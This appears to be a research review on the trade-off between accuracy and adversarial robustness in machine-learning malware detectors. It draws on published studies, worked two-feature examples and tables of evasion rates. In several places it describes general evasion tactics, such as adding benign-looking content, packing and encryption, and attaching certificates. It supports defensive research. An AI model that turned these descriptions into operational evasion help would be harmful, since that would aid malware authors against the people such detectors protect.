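The formula also requires random noise on every feature, but this detector adds noise to only about 8 percent of them in each copy. Suppose the classifier flags a program when one feature is below 5, and the program's value for that feature is just under 5. The classifier flags the 20 percent of copies in which the feature is zero, the 72 percent in which it is unchanged, and about half of the 8 percent in which it receives noise. With 96 percent of the votes for flagging, the formula gives a certified radius R of about 0.2. But raising the feature to slightly above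 5 cuts those votes to 24 percent, because the classifier no longer flags the copies in which the feature is unchanged. A change far smaller than R can therefore reverse the verdict, so R is not a valid guarantee for this design.

The attack experiments do not clearly show that smoothing protects against a deliberate attacker. Giri and colleagues used an automated tool to rewrite the code of malicious programs, but the ordinary detector still caught 99.80 percent of the rewritten programs, compared with 99.86 percent for the smoothed one. A clear difference appeared only when they added random noise to the feature vectors, which is a weaker test than an attacker who looks for the worst change.

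### Defences that a stronger attack broke

Without a valid certificate, a detector's robustness may not hold against a better attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) re-examined eight Android detectors, including an ordinary network, with a new attack designed for yes-or-no features. The strongest defence in earlier tests was PAD-SMA, which combines adversarial training with a second network that detects signs of alteration. It had remained more than 83 percent accurate against 15 attacks with no limit on the number of changed features.

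The table compares four of the detectors. The last two columns give the percentage of malware that evaded detection when the attacker could change up to ten features and when the attacker could change any number.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | False-positive rate | Evasion, up to 10 features | Evasion, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.38% | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.24% | 6.45% | 51.35% | 99.45% |
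| AT-MaxMA, also adversarially trained | 94.86% | 9.61% | 23.32% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 94.43% | 10.43% | 36.34% | 94.56% |

PAD-SMA lost about three percentage points of clean accuracy, yet it resisted only about 5 percent of attacks when the attacker could change any number of features. The hardened detectors did better when the attacker could change only a few features, so they gained some protection against weak attackers for the accuracy they lost. Whether that protection matters depends on how many features a real attacker can change.

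Attacks on PAD-SMA succeeded 3.32 percent of the time when the attacker ignored its second network, but 94.56 percent of the time when the attacker took both networks into account. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the defence was almost perfectly robust for a small loss of accuracy.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only feature vectors, and some of the changed vectors may not correspond to any working app, so real attackers might succeed less often. Their results still undermine the earlier evidence for PAD-SMA, because the 15 gradient-based attacks in the earlier test also work by changing features.

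PAD-SMA missed less unaltered malware than the ordinary network, 0.81 percent instead of 2.13 percent, but it raised more than three times as many false alarms. Some of the lost clean accuracy may therefore come from flagging more programs of both kinds, and comparing the two detectors at the same false-positive rate would show whether it does. The clean accuracy figures also treat every program that the second network flags as suspicious as malicious. If PAD-SMA instead sets aside 4.56 percent of programs for further analysis, its accuracy on the rest is 95.62 percent.

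### Monotone models in a deployed product

Antivirus companies don't have to rely on a single classifier. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* describes a typical product as a sequence of signatures, static classifiers and dynamic analysis, in which each layer passes on only the programs it cannot classify with confidence. In its experiments, stricter filtering reduced computation with little loss of detection, but made the whole system easier to evade. Attackers can try to get an early layer to confidently classify their malware as benign, and the later layers have less data to learn from.

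Microsoft says that the monotone models in its own product detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, but catch some that the ordinary models miss because attackers have added benign-looking features. It had deployed three monotone models, one of which blocked malware that no other model blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft gives no false-positive rates and no total for the ordinary models, so we cannot tell how much accuracy it would lose by using monotone models alone. The deployment shows that a model with lower overall detection can still be useful in a real product.

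Suppose a product in the first two-feature example combines the Bayes rule and the best robust rule by flagging any program that either one flags. It passes only programs that have g and lack s. Out of 100 malicious and 100 legitimate programs, it catches 98 malicious ones and passes 81 legitimate ones, for a clean accuracy of 89.5 percent. If attackers add g to all their malware, it still catches the 80 malicious ones with s, for a robust accuracy of 80.5 percent.

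The combination's clean accuracy is half a point lower than the Bayes rule's, but its robust accuracy is 35.5 points higher. Its robust accuracy is still 4.5 points below that of the best robust rule because it raises nine more false alarms. In Microsoft's product, by contrast, another model combines the outputs of the individual classifiers. If that model can override a monotone classifier's malicious label when other classifiers label the file benign, attackers may still be able to evade the product by adding benign-looking content.

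## Whether disguised malware can still be told from legitimate software

How much accuracy the best possible detector must give up to be robust depends largely on how much malware and legitimate software overlap once attackers can make any permitted change. Experiments on existing detectors cannot show how large that loss is.

Malicious and legitimate programs can overlap at three levels. They may do the same things when they run. They may behave differently but come in files that look alike until someone runs them. Or their files may differ in ways that the detector's features do not record. Only overlap in behaviour limits every detector that judges only the program itself. Defenders may be able to remove the other two kinds of overlap by measuring more features or running the program.

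### Overlap in behaviour

An intruder can control a computer with the same remote-administration program that a company's support staff use. The file and its behaviour are the same, so a detector would need other information, such as who installed the program. This overlap lowers both the best possible clean accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy, because the attacker doesn't have to alter anything. It widens the gap between the two only if attackers can adapt other malware to work through such tools.

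Some resemblances are weaker than this. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes a detector in which several AI agents compare a program's code with stored examples. It wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of legitimate programs, including network-diagnostic tools whose code resembles the code malware uses to contact its operator, and programs with complex encryption or compression routines. The resemblance is in the code's structure, so a detector that observed what the programs did might tell them from malware.

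Nobody has measured behavioural overlap directly, but disputed labels give a rough indication of it. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues compared labels from antivirus products, a security vendor's sandbox and an existing dataset, and discarded 4,113 of 85,984 Windows programs (4.8 percent) because the sources disagreed. Even if all of these were truly ambiguous, the Bayes rule would classify at least half of them correctly, so discarding them would hide at most 2.4 percentage points of its error.

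Many disagreements over whether a program is malware probably come from differences between antivirus products rather than from the programs. According to *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of Android apps, some products flag files aggressively and others conservatively. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) reports that VirusTotal updates its scanners and retests stored apps, so a label can change while the app stays the same. Scanners may also examine different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), VirusTotal flagged 7.75 percent of 67,453 downloadable packages and another scanner flagged 48.71 percent, with little overlap between the two sets.

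Many antivirus products can also give the same wrong verdict. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 legitimate programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 and ran them through Themida, a commercial tool that hides a program's contents. Afterward, 564 of them were each flagged by more than ten antivirus products. A researcher who required only four detections, as in *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), would label all 564 malicious.

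Leaving doubtful files out of a dataset can also hide real ambiguity. The original *EMBER* (2018) dataset labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and benign only if none did. Its creators call it "relatively 'easy'". Joyce and colleagues used a lower threshold for EMBER2024, but also left out the files in between.

### Packed and encrypted files

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it when it runs. Both malware authors and legitimate developers use packers. In a vendor's data that Aghakhani and colleagues studied, 75 percent of the malware and up to 50 percent of the legitimate software were packed. They also cite a study of three million web downloads that found 69 packers, more than half of which were used on both malicious and legitimate programs.

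Packing is therefore a poor sign of malice, but packed malware can still differ from packed legitimate software. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a random forest only on packed programs, spread evenly over nine packers. It missed 11.16 percent of malware and raised false alarms on 12.24 percent of legitimate programs. Many packers leave parts of the original file readable, such as the headers of embedded resources. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) likewise reports that packing was less strongly linked to misclassification than one might expect.

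However, a packer can remove nearly all of this evidence. Aghakhani and colleagues wrote one that encrypts the whole program, then trained and tested a classifier on files packed with it. The classifier was 72.67 percent accurate, mainly because the legitimate programs in the collection were larger, which also affected their entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. When the researchers removed size and entropy and chose the other features from a balanced set of these files, accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Size is also an unreliable clue against an attacker, who can make a file larger by adding content.

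A detector that uses only such features must either flag or pass almost everything packed this way. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how many legitimate developers use equally thorough encryption. If none did, the detector could flag all such programs without false alarms. The 50 percent figure covers every kind of packer, so it does not show how common this encryption is in legitimate software.

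The complete files of malicious and legitimate programs still differ after packing. The packer stores its decryption key in the file, so a detector could in principle recover the original program. More generally, if a malicious and a legitimate program behave differently under the same conditions, their files must differ somewhere, although finding the difference may take too much computation.

Running the program avoids some of that computation, but malware often checks for a sandbox and hides its behaviour if it finds one. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also warns that removing obfuscation is impractical in many settings because of the software or hardware it requires. A deployed product may therefore still face overlap between malware and legitimate software that a defender could remove in principle.

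### Different programs with the same features

Feature extraction discards information, so it can give different programs identical features. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined datasets of images made from programs' bytes for use by classifiers. One dataset, MaleX, contains about 1.04 million Windows programs. No two of its files are identical, but 13.3 percent of the images have an exact copy. Groups of identical images that include both malware and legitimate software account for 17,317 programs.

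A classifier that uses only the image must classify every program in such a group the same way. If it always chooses the group's more common label, it misclassifies at most half of the 17,317 programs, or about 0.8 percent of the collection. Some of these conflicts may come from wrong labels rather than lost information, since MaleX lists 19 programs as both malicious and benign.

Different features can remove some of the overlap. MaleX also provides an image of each program based on how often each pair of byte values occurs together. Only 6.4 percent of these images have an exact copy, about half the earlier share. On MOTIF, a collection of malware from many families, Larson and Leach found near-duplicates among 19.7 percent of byte images but only 2.2 percent of EMBER feature vectors. The best classifier using EMBER features identified the malware's family with 73.9 percent accuracy, compared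 with 63.6 percent for a network that used the images. These comparisons involve unaltered programs, so they do not show which features would separate the classes best under attack.

Duplicates can also make classes look easier to separate than they are. In AndroDex, a dataset of images of malicious and legitimate Android apps, 44.3 percent of test images had an exact or near copy in the training data. When Larson and Leach removed such copies, a network's accuracy fell from 96.3 to 92.7 percent. In a separate test, a network trained on the original apps was 92.8 percent accurate on originals and 79.2 percent accurate on obfuscated versions. The images therefore still contained some useful evidence after obfuscation, although an attacker who targeted the network might have removed more of it.

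### Classifiers that rely on irrelevant content

Recent studies suggest that detectors often rely on parts of a file that have little to do with what the program does. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each byte contributed to the verdicts of MalConv and a deeper network, BBDNN. It measured the contributions of the program's code and of slack bytes, the unused padding between sections.

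| Network | Type of program | Code | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Legitimate | 54% | 26% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51% | 9% |
| BBDNN | Legitimate | 48% | 41% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55% | 11% |

Code contributed more than padding in every case, but padding mattered much more for legitimate programs than for malware. The sample had only 210 programs of each kind. All the legitimate ones came from a single Windows 11 system folder, so part of the difference may reflect how Microsoft builds its software.

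Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, tested whether changing the training data would make classifiers rely more on behaviour. Each dataset was half packed malware and half legitimate software, and across the datasets they increased how much of the legitimate software was packed, from none to all. They then approximated each classifier with a simple decision tree and inspected its most important features by hand.

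When none of the legitimate programs were packed, the most important feature was usually a short string left by a compiler. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 legitimate programs but in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones. Packing legitimate programs made this string less useful, and the classifier then relied mostly on traces of digital certificates. Even when every program was packed, certificate and text patterns remained the most important features. Overall, Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85 to 90 percent of the important features did not reflect malicious behaviour.

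Some of these features are easy to alter. Demetrio notes that adding a signed certificate to malware can make it look legitimate to detectors that use hand-made features. But a classifier's reliance on such a feature does not prove that better ones are missing. Training favors the features that best separate the training data, even if others would hold up better after a change.

An experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues shows that a classifier can fail on altered programs even when its features still separate malware from legitimate software well. They trained a classifier on programs as found in the wild, then tested it on programs they had packed with a tool called Petite. Using all features, it wrongly flagged 74.85 percent of the legitimate programs. A classifier that used only the Rich Header, a block of metadata about the tools that built the program, wrongly flagged 8.44 percent and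 missed only 1.54 percent of the malware. The first classifier had access to the same metadata but relied on features that packing disrupted. The experiment does not establish that the Rich Header is a robust feature, because an attacker might alter it too.

### Estimating the overlap from samples

A researcher could measure overlap without relying on any particular classifier by applying the matching bound to a sample with equal numbers of malicious and legitimate programs. The researcher would link each malicious program to every legitimate one whose features an attacker could give it, then find the largest set of links in which no program appears twice. The lowest possible robust error on the sample is half the fraction of its malicious programs that appear in that set. Repeating the calculation without the attacker's changes gives the lowest clean error, and the difference between the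 two errors measures how much overlap the attacker adds.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) calls the network of links a conflict graph and uses it to bound errors in predicted probabilities. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the graph to more than two classes.

Researchers have made this calculation for images, but apparently not for malware. In the closest work, Herzog and colleagues found that 32 percent of malicious Android apps had all their features present together in some legitimate app when they used 10,000 features, and 3 percent when they used the full set. These are exactly the apps that would have links in the graph if attackers could only add features. If malicious and legitimate apps were equally common, the lowest robust error on the sample would therefore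 be at most 16 percent with 10,000 features and 1.5 percent with the full set. It could be much lower, because many malicious apps may share the same few legitimate counterparts, and the matching can use each counterpart only once. As noted earlier, though, the full set includes features too specific to help with new malware.

### Why a sample can understate the overlap

The number of possible feature vectors grows exponentially with the number of features, so even a large sample contains few programs that an attacker could make identical. As Zhang and Sun point out, a dataset's Bayes error is zero if no two identical inputs in it have different labels. But the next program collected could have the same features as an earlier one and a different label.

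Suppose malware and legitimate software are completely indistinguishable. Each program has 50 independent yes-or-no features, and each feature is present half the time in both classes. No classifier can do better than guessing, so the true lowest error is 50 percent. Suppose the attacker can set 20 of the features at will, and a researcher collects a million programs of each class. A malicious program has a link to a legitimate one only if the other 30 features agree, which gives about

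1,000,000² / 2³⁰ ≈ 931 links

Even if the matching could use all of them, the estimated lowest error would be less than 0.05 percent.

The estimate improves when the features that attackers cannot alter have few combinations. If the attacker could set 40 of the 50 features, the remaining ten would have only 1,024 combinations. The sample would contain nearly a thousand programs of each class for every combination, and the estimate would be about 49 percent. A researcher can check for this problem by increasing the sample size. In the version with 931 links, doubling the sample would roughly double the estimated error, which would clearly show that the sample is too small.

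The image results may have the same weakness. Bhagoji and colleagues found that an attacker would need a much larger budget to make two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs indistinguishable than two handwritten digits, and concluded that the photographs were better separated. But their network was less accurate on the photographs (97 percent, against 99.9 percent on the digits), and adversarial training on the photographs stopped working at a smaller attack budget. Each photograph has about four times as many pixel values as a digit image, so with 2,000 images per class, the photographs may have been farther apart for that reason alone.

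Omitting a change that attackers can make also makes the estimate of the lowest robust error too low. In the first two-feature example, a researcher who overlooked that attackers could remove s would estimate it at 15 percent instead of 50. He et al. report that recent attacks have altered function-call features that many defences assumed to be robust.

Linking feature vectors without checking that the change leaves a working program can make the estimate too high, because it may create pairs that no attacker could produce. Wrong labels can also add or remove pairs, but changing one program's label changes the largest matching by at most one pair. If 1 percent of all labels are wrong, the estimated error therefore shifts by at most about one percentage point.

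## How false-alarm limits, base rates and adapting attackers change the answer

So far, accuracy has mostly meant the share of correct verdicts when malicious and legitimate programs are equally common. In deployment, malware is much rarer and users tolerate few false alarms. PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 but dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). Whether robustness reduces performance can depend on whether a study tests detectors on equal numbers of malicious and legitimate programs or under deployment conditions.

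### The two-feature example with 1 percent malware

In the second version of the two-feature example, the unalterable feature s appears in 95 percent of malware and 5 percent of legitimate software. That version had no trade-off when malware and legitimate software were equally common. Suppose instead that only 100 of every 10,000 programs are malicious.

| Features present | Malicious | Legitimate | Most accurate verdict |
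|---|---|---|---|
| s only | 85.5 | 49.5 | flag |
| s and g | 9.5 | 445.5 | pass |
| neither | 4.5 | 940.5 | pass |
| g only | 0.5 | 8,464.5 | pass |

The Bayes rule now flags only programs that have s and lack the benign-looking content g. It makes 64 errors, for a clean accuracy of 99.36 percent. Once attackers add g to all their malware, it catches none of it and still raises 49.5 false alarms, so its accuracy falls to about 98.5 percent. The most robust rule flags nothing and scores 99.0 percent with or without an attack. Flagging every program with s would score only 95 percent, because it would raise 495 false alarms to catch 95 malicious programs.

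There is now a trade-off, although the programs, the features and the attacker are the same as before. It costs only 0.36 points of accuracy, but that small figure hides the loss of all detection. The trade-off also comes and goes as malware becomes rarer:

| Share of malware | Most accurate rule | Its clean accuracy | Most robust rule | Its clean and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | flag s | 95.0% | flag s | 95.0% |
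| 10% | flag s without g | 98.1% | flag s | 95.0% |
| 1% | flag s without g | 99.36% | flag nothing | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | flag nothing | 99.9% | flag nothing | 99.9% |

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness exists only when the share of malware is between about 0.6 and 32 percent. Below that range, even the most accurate rule flags nothing.

Accuracy gives these odd results because it weights a missed malicious program and a false alarm equally. If a miss is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the case with 1 percent malware becomes equivalent to the case with equal classes. Flagging every program with s is then best with or without an attack, so there is no trade-off.

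### A limit on false alarms

Developers often avoid choosing such a weight by fixing the false-positive rate and measuring the share of malware the detector catches. Neither rate depends on how common malware is. In the example, the best possible detection rates at different false-positive limits are as follows.

| Highest allowed false-positive rate | Best detection without an attack | Best guaranteed detection under attack |
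|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 86.6% | 19.0% |
| 2% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

At a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, the same rule is best in both columns, so there is no trade-off. At 0.5 percent, flagging programs with s but not g catches 85.5 percent of unaltered malware but none after an attack. To guarantee any detection after an attack, a rule must treat programs with s the same whether or not they have g. Flagging all of them would cause ten times the allowed number of false alarms, so the best such rule flags a random tenth of them, which catches 9.5 percent of malware.

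Even this guarantee assumes that attackers cannot repeat the random draw. If the detector chose its tenth using a number computed from the file's bytes, an attacker could alter the file until it fell outside that tenth. A non-random rule that uses only s and g cannot guarantee any detection at this limit.

Knowing more about legitimate software can remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* notes that products use allowlists, which identify known legitimate files by a hash, a short value computed from the whole file. Malware cannot get onto the list by adding benign-looking content. If an allowlist covered 90 percent of the legitimate programs with each combination of features, flagging every program with s that is not on the list would have a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. This rule would catch 95 percent of malware with or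 without an attack, and no rule could do better at that limit.

### Class imbalance in theory

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that unequal classes can create a trade-off by themselves. They study two classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and equal noise in every direction. An attacker can move any example, from either class, by a distance of up to ε, which is less than the length of μ. If π is the share of the positive class, let q = ln((1 − π)/π). The Bayes rule labels x positive when

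x·μ > q/2

and the most robust rule does so when

x·μ > (q/2) / (1 − ε/‖μ‖)

When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the two rules are identical. Otherwise they differ, and no classifier maximizes both standard and robust accuracy, however much data or computation the designer has. The robust rule is the Bayes rule for data in which the rarer class is even rarer. For example, suppose positives make up 20 percent of examples (four negatives per positive) and the attacker can move an example half the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the means. The robust rule is then the Bayes rule for data with 16 negatives per positive.

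In their example with these proportions, μ has length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. By the formulas, the robust rule raises robust accuracy from 79.2 to 81.4 percent and lowers clean accuracy from 88.8 to 86.3 percent. The share of unaltered positives that the classifier catches falls much further, from 62 to 35 percent.

This result does not carry over directly to malware, because it assumes the attacker can also turn negatives into false alarms. If the attacker alters only positives, the same line of proof instead gives a trade-off when the two classes are equally common, since the robust rule lowers its threshold to catch disguised positives. In the example, the trade-off vanishes when positives make up about 18 percent of the data and returns when they become rarer.

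The trade-off disappears when the false-positive rate is fixed. The best rules all compare x·μ with a threshold, and the false-positive limit determines that threshold, so the same rule catches the most positives both before and after an attack. In the two-feature example, a strict limit on false alarms had the opposite effect and created a trade-off. A theorem about accuracy therefore doesn't automatically apply to detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

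### Measurements at low false-positive rates

Huynh, Huynh and Trinh (2026), in *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, recommend testing detectors at false-positive rates of 0.1 percent or less, on programs newer than the training data. They report that a standard detector for EMBER2024 catches about 94 percent of malware at a 1 percent false-positive rate, but far less of the malware that antivirus products initially missed. Measuring such low rates requires many legitimate files. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a test with 1,000 legitimate files would produce only one false alarm on average, and estimating the rate to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100,000.

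Li and colleagues measured how training a Windows malware detector to resist attacks affected its accuracy at false-positive rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent. Averaged over these rates, the original detector caught 70.3 percent of unaltered malware, but attacks that slightly changed every pixel of the program's image always evaded it. Training against small pixel changes lowered detection of unaltered malware to 66.6 percent, and a stronger attack still succeeded 75.9 percent of the time. Training against larger changes cut the stronger attack's success rate to 12.1 percent but lowered detection to 57.5 percent. The trade-off among these detectors is clear, but the results cover only one training method and pixel changes that may not correspond to any working program.

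Li and colleagues' results also suggest that robustness can depend on the false-alarm limit. Attacks evaded one hardened detector 18 percent of the time when the limit was 2 percent, 27 percent when it was 1 percent and 40 percent when it was 0.5 percent. Under a stricter limit, a program needs a higher score to be flagged, so an attacker may not have to lower the score as far. The comparison is rough, because they attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors had caught at the chosen limit. That left 54 programs in one month at the strictest limit.

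Montaruli and colleagues hardened a malware detector by training it on malicious packages with obfuscated source code, which made it 2.5 times as robust to such obfuscation. They compared it with the original detector on 122,398 packages as they appeared on PyPI over 80 days. The hardened detector found six more obfuscated malicious packages than the original but two fewer unobfuscated ones. Hardening thus made detection slightly worse on unobfuscated malware but better overall, because some of the malware in circulation was already obfuscated. The differences are too small to establish the size of either effect.

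In a separate 37-day trial, Montaruli and colleagues tuned a detector to a 0.1 percent false-positive rate. Among about 2,500 new packages a day, they found an average of 2.48 malicious ones and had 2.18 false alarms. At that volume, a 1 percent rate would mean about 25 false alarms a day. A company that checks only the packages it uses can accept a higher rate. For one such company, they set the detector to 10 percent and got 1.24 false alarms a day.

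Some comparisons of robust detectors do not hold the false-positive rate constant. Ponte and colleagues set most of the detectors in their benchmark to a rate of 1 percent but left certified detectors with an ordinary majority vote, because changing the vote might invalidate the certificate. Some certificates do allow such changes. Huang and colleagues, for example, derived theirs for different vote thresholds. When false-positive rates differ, they may account for part of a measured difference in detection.

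### When changes have a price

The two-feature example assumes that attackers will add g whenever it helps, but they may not bother if the change takes more effort than evading the detector is worth. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects can change their features with some effort. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes it as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then decides whether to alter an input.

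The Contestant gains 2 units by turning a rejection into an acceptance, so it changes its input only if the change costs less than 2 units. The Jury wants the verdict on the altered input to match the original input's true label. In one of the paper's examples, a spammer's message contains a link to malware. Removing the link would help the message get past a filter but would defeat its purpose.

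The problem is easy to solve when each input has its own effort level and changing one input into another takes only the difference between their levels. Any Contestant who can reach some accepted input can reach the accepted input with the lowest level. The Jury can therefore also accept every input at or above that level without changing who gets accepted. The best rule is a single threshold on effort level, which the Jury can learn efficiently even if the true labels follow a rule that is infeasible to learn.

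For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, unless P = PLS, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment improves. P = PLS would mean that every problem solvable by repeated small improvements can also be solved quickly, which is considered unlikely.

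If only malware authors respond to the classifier, prices determine which changes count as permitted, and the definition of robust accuracy can stay the same. But attackers value evasion differently, so a given change may be worthwhile for only some of them. In the example with a 0.5 percent false-positive rate, the rule that flags s without g catches 85.5 percent of the malware when its authors don't add g, and none when they do. It catches more malware overall than the robust rule, which catches 9.5 percent, unless at least about 89 percent of malware authors would add g. A designer who knew that most attackers would not add g could reasonably choose the less robust rule.

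### Repeated attack and retraining

Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. Suppose attackers lose nothing by adding g, and the defender retrains only on the latest malware. After attackers add g to all their malware, the best detector at a 0.5 percent false-positive rate flags a random ninth of programs with both s and g, and catches 10.6 percent of the altered malware. Attackers can then stop adding g, which reduces detection to about 1 percent. The defender goes back to flagging programs with s but not g, and the cycle repeats.

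The cycle has a balance point where neither side gains by changing. The defender flags a random tenth of the programs that have s. Attackers add g until 90 percent of malware has it, the same share as in legitimate software, so the presence of g gives the defender no information.

A defender can also escape a cycle by training on all earlier attacks, not only the latest. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, tested this approach on three families of Windows malware. For each family, they trained a random forest on EMBER features, then altered the malware in the training data with an automated tool until it evaded the detector. They added the successful versions to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process for three to five rounds. The evasion rates in the table come from new attacks on separate test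 programs.

| Malware family | Evasion before hardening | After one retraining | After repeated retraining | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 90%, 98% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 98%, 100% |

Retraining once barely protected against altered DCRat malware, but repeated retraining stopped every attack that used it. Progress was uneven for Strab, with successive rounds producing 128, 118, 25, 99 and then 1 new evasive programs. Clean accuracy did not fall for any family. The results show that a detector can lose accuracy or remain vulnerable because its developer stopped retraining too early, not because robustness is impossible.

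These results are weaker evidence about a trade-off in general. Jurečková and colleagues used only 250 malicious and 250 legitimate samples per family, including training data, and each detector had to recognise just one family. The evasion rates are consistent with a test set of about 50 malicious programs, so even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The test also had too few legitimate programs to measure a false-positive rate of 1 percent, let alone 0.1 percent.

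Jurečková and colleagues interpret the point at which attacks stop succeeding as an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. But they used the same attack tool in every round, so the detector may not be robust to other attacks.

Herzog and colleagues ran a longer contest with Android apps, about 10 percent of which were malicious. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, then updated each detector every month with correct labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about. Without attacks, their best ordinary detector had an F1 score of 48.1 over 30 test months, and their monotone detector scored 38.4. These scores look low partly because F1 falls as malware becomes rarer. The rule that flags every program with s would score 95 if half the programs were malware, but only 79 if 10 percent were.

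In the next test, an attacker added benign content to every malicious app, and the altered apps entered the monthly retraining. This retraining cut the share of detected malware that attackers could disguise from 96.5 to 24.5 percent for the ordinary detector, but its F1 score still dropped to 36.7. When the attacker kept adding content until the detector was confident enough that analysts would probably not review the app, the F1 score dropped to 30.3. The monotone detector's F1 score stayed at 38.4 in both cases because added content could not lower its suspicion scores.

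The monotone detector therefore does 9.7 points worse than the ordinary detector when nobody attacks, and 1.7 or 8.1 points better when every malware author does. If only some malware authors disguised their apps, the ordinary detector might still do better.

### Theorems about a fixed distribution

Clean and robust accuracy are both defined for a fixed distribution P of unaltered programs. A theorem about P can establish what a detector guarantees when attackers alter malware in permitted ways. The guarantee holds however cleverly attackers learn from earlier attempts, because robust accuracy is already measured against their best response. A proof that no detector can offer a better guarantee limits what defenders achieve in practice only if attackers make that best response. A detector can do better than its guarantee against attackers who are slow to respond or unwilling to spend the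 money or effort that changes require.

A theorem about P also cannot settle the whole contest between attackers and defenders, because malware that researchers call unaltered may already have been changed to evade earlier detectors. Suppose a researcher collects data from the two-feature example after attackers have reached the balance point, with g in 90 percent of malware. At a 0.5 percent false-positive rate, the best detection rate is now 9.5 percent with or without further attack, so the researcher would correctly find no trade-off in this data. Before attackers adapted, a detector could catch 85.5 percent of malware at the same false-positive rate. The trade-off disappeared because attackers had already removed the evidence that a less robust detector would have used.

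New malware isn't always an altered version of old malware, either, and a list of changes that attackers can make to existing programs does not cover a program written from scratch. In Li and colleagues' data, between 27 and 50 percent of the malware families seen each month had not appeared the month before. In the Android apps that Herzog and colleagues studied, 85 percent of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year.

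Legitimate software changes too. If the share of legitimate programs with s rose from 5 to 10 percent, the rule that flags s would raise twice as many false alarms, even if attackers did nothing. Li and colleagues could not test for such changes because their legitimate files had no collection dates, so they assumed the distribution of legitimate software was stable.

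## What a research programme would have to prove

Nobody has yet measured how much accuracy a malware classifier must lose to be robust on real programs. Settling the question would take five results. Researchers would need a complete model of the changes attackers can make, a lower bound on the accuracy loss that holds for every possible detector, and a certified detector that comes close to that bound. They would also need to know how much data and computation it takes to train such a detector, and how long the other results stay true as software and attackers change.

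### What to measure

Let φ(z) be everything a detector observes about a program z, such as its features, its bytes or a log of its behaviour. Among all classifiers that use only φ(z), let r be the lowest clean risk and r_A the lowest robust risk. A classifier's shortfall is the total amount by which it misses these two minima:

Shortfall of f = [R(f) − r] + [R_A(f) − r_A]

Let S be the smallest shortfall that any classifier can achieve. Provided the minima exist, there is a trade-off if and only if S is above zero.

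In the first two-feature example, r is 10 percent and r_A is 15 percent. The rule based on s has an error of 15 percent on both measures, so its shortfall is five points, and no rule does better. In the case with removable marks, flagging every marked program is best on both measures, so S is zero.

The clean accuracy lost to robustness is at least S, because a classifier with the best robust accuracy can fall short only in clean accuracy. S is easier to estimate than this loss, which depends on classifiers with exactly the best robust accuracy that no finite sample can identify. For products that limit false alarms, researchers could replace both risks with the share of malware missed at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent.

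### A model of what attackers can change

The set A(z) should contain nearly every disguised version of z that a real attacker would produce. Let q be the share of disguised malware that falls outside it. To estimate q, researchers could publish their definition of A(z), then collect disguised malware that appears later, along with the undisguised originals. If none of 300 randomly chosen cases falls outside the set for its original, q is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

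A small q is not enough, because attackers have little reason to use a change until a detector forces them to. Independent testers who know how the detector works would also have to look for working malware that the model does not cover. The model fails if they find an easy change that works on much of the malware. If they find none, the model has passed a hard test, but searching cannot prove that it is complete.

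Researchers can reduce their dependence on a perfect model of the attacker by using two lists of changes to malware. The short list would contain only changes that testers have shown to leave malware working, and the long list would contain everything an attacker might plausibly do. A lower bound on robust error that uses the short list still holds if attackers can make more changes, and a robustness certificate for the long list still holds if they can make fewer. As long as attackers can make every change on the short list and none outside the long one, inaccuracies in the lists make the results less conclusive but not false.

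This work requires datasets that include the programs themselves. Gimenez and colleagues note that common Windows datasets such as EMBER contain only features, so researchers cannot use them to check whether altered malware still runs.

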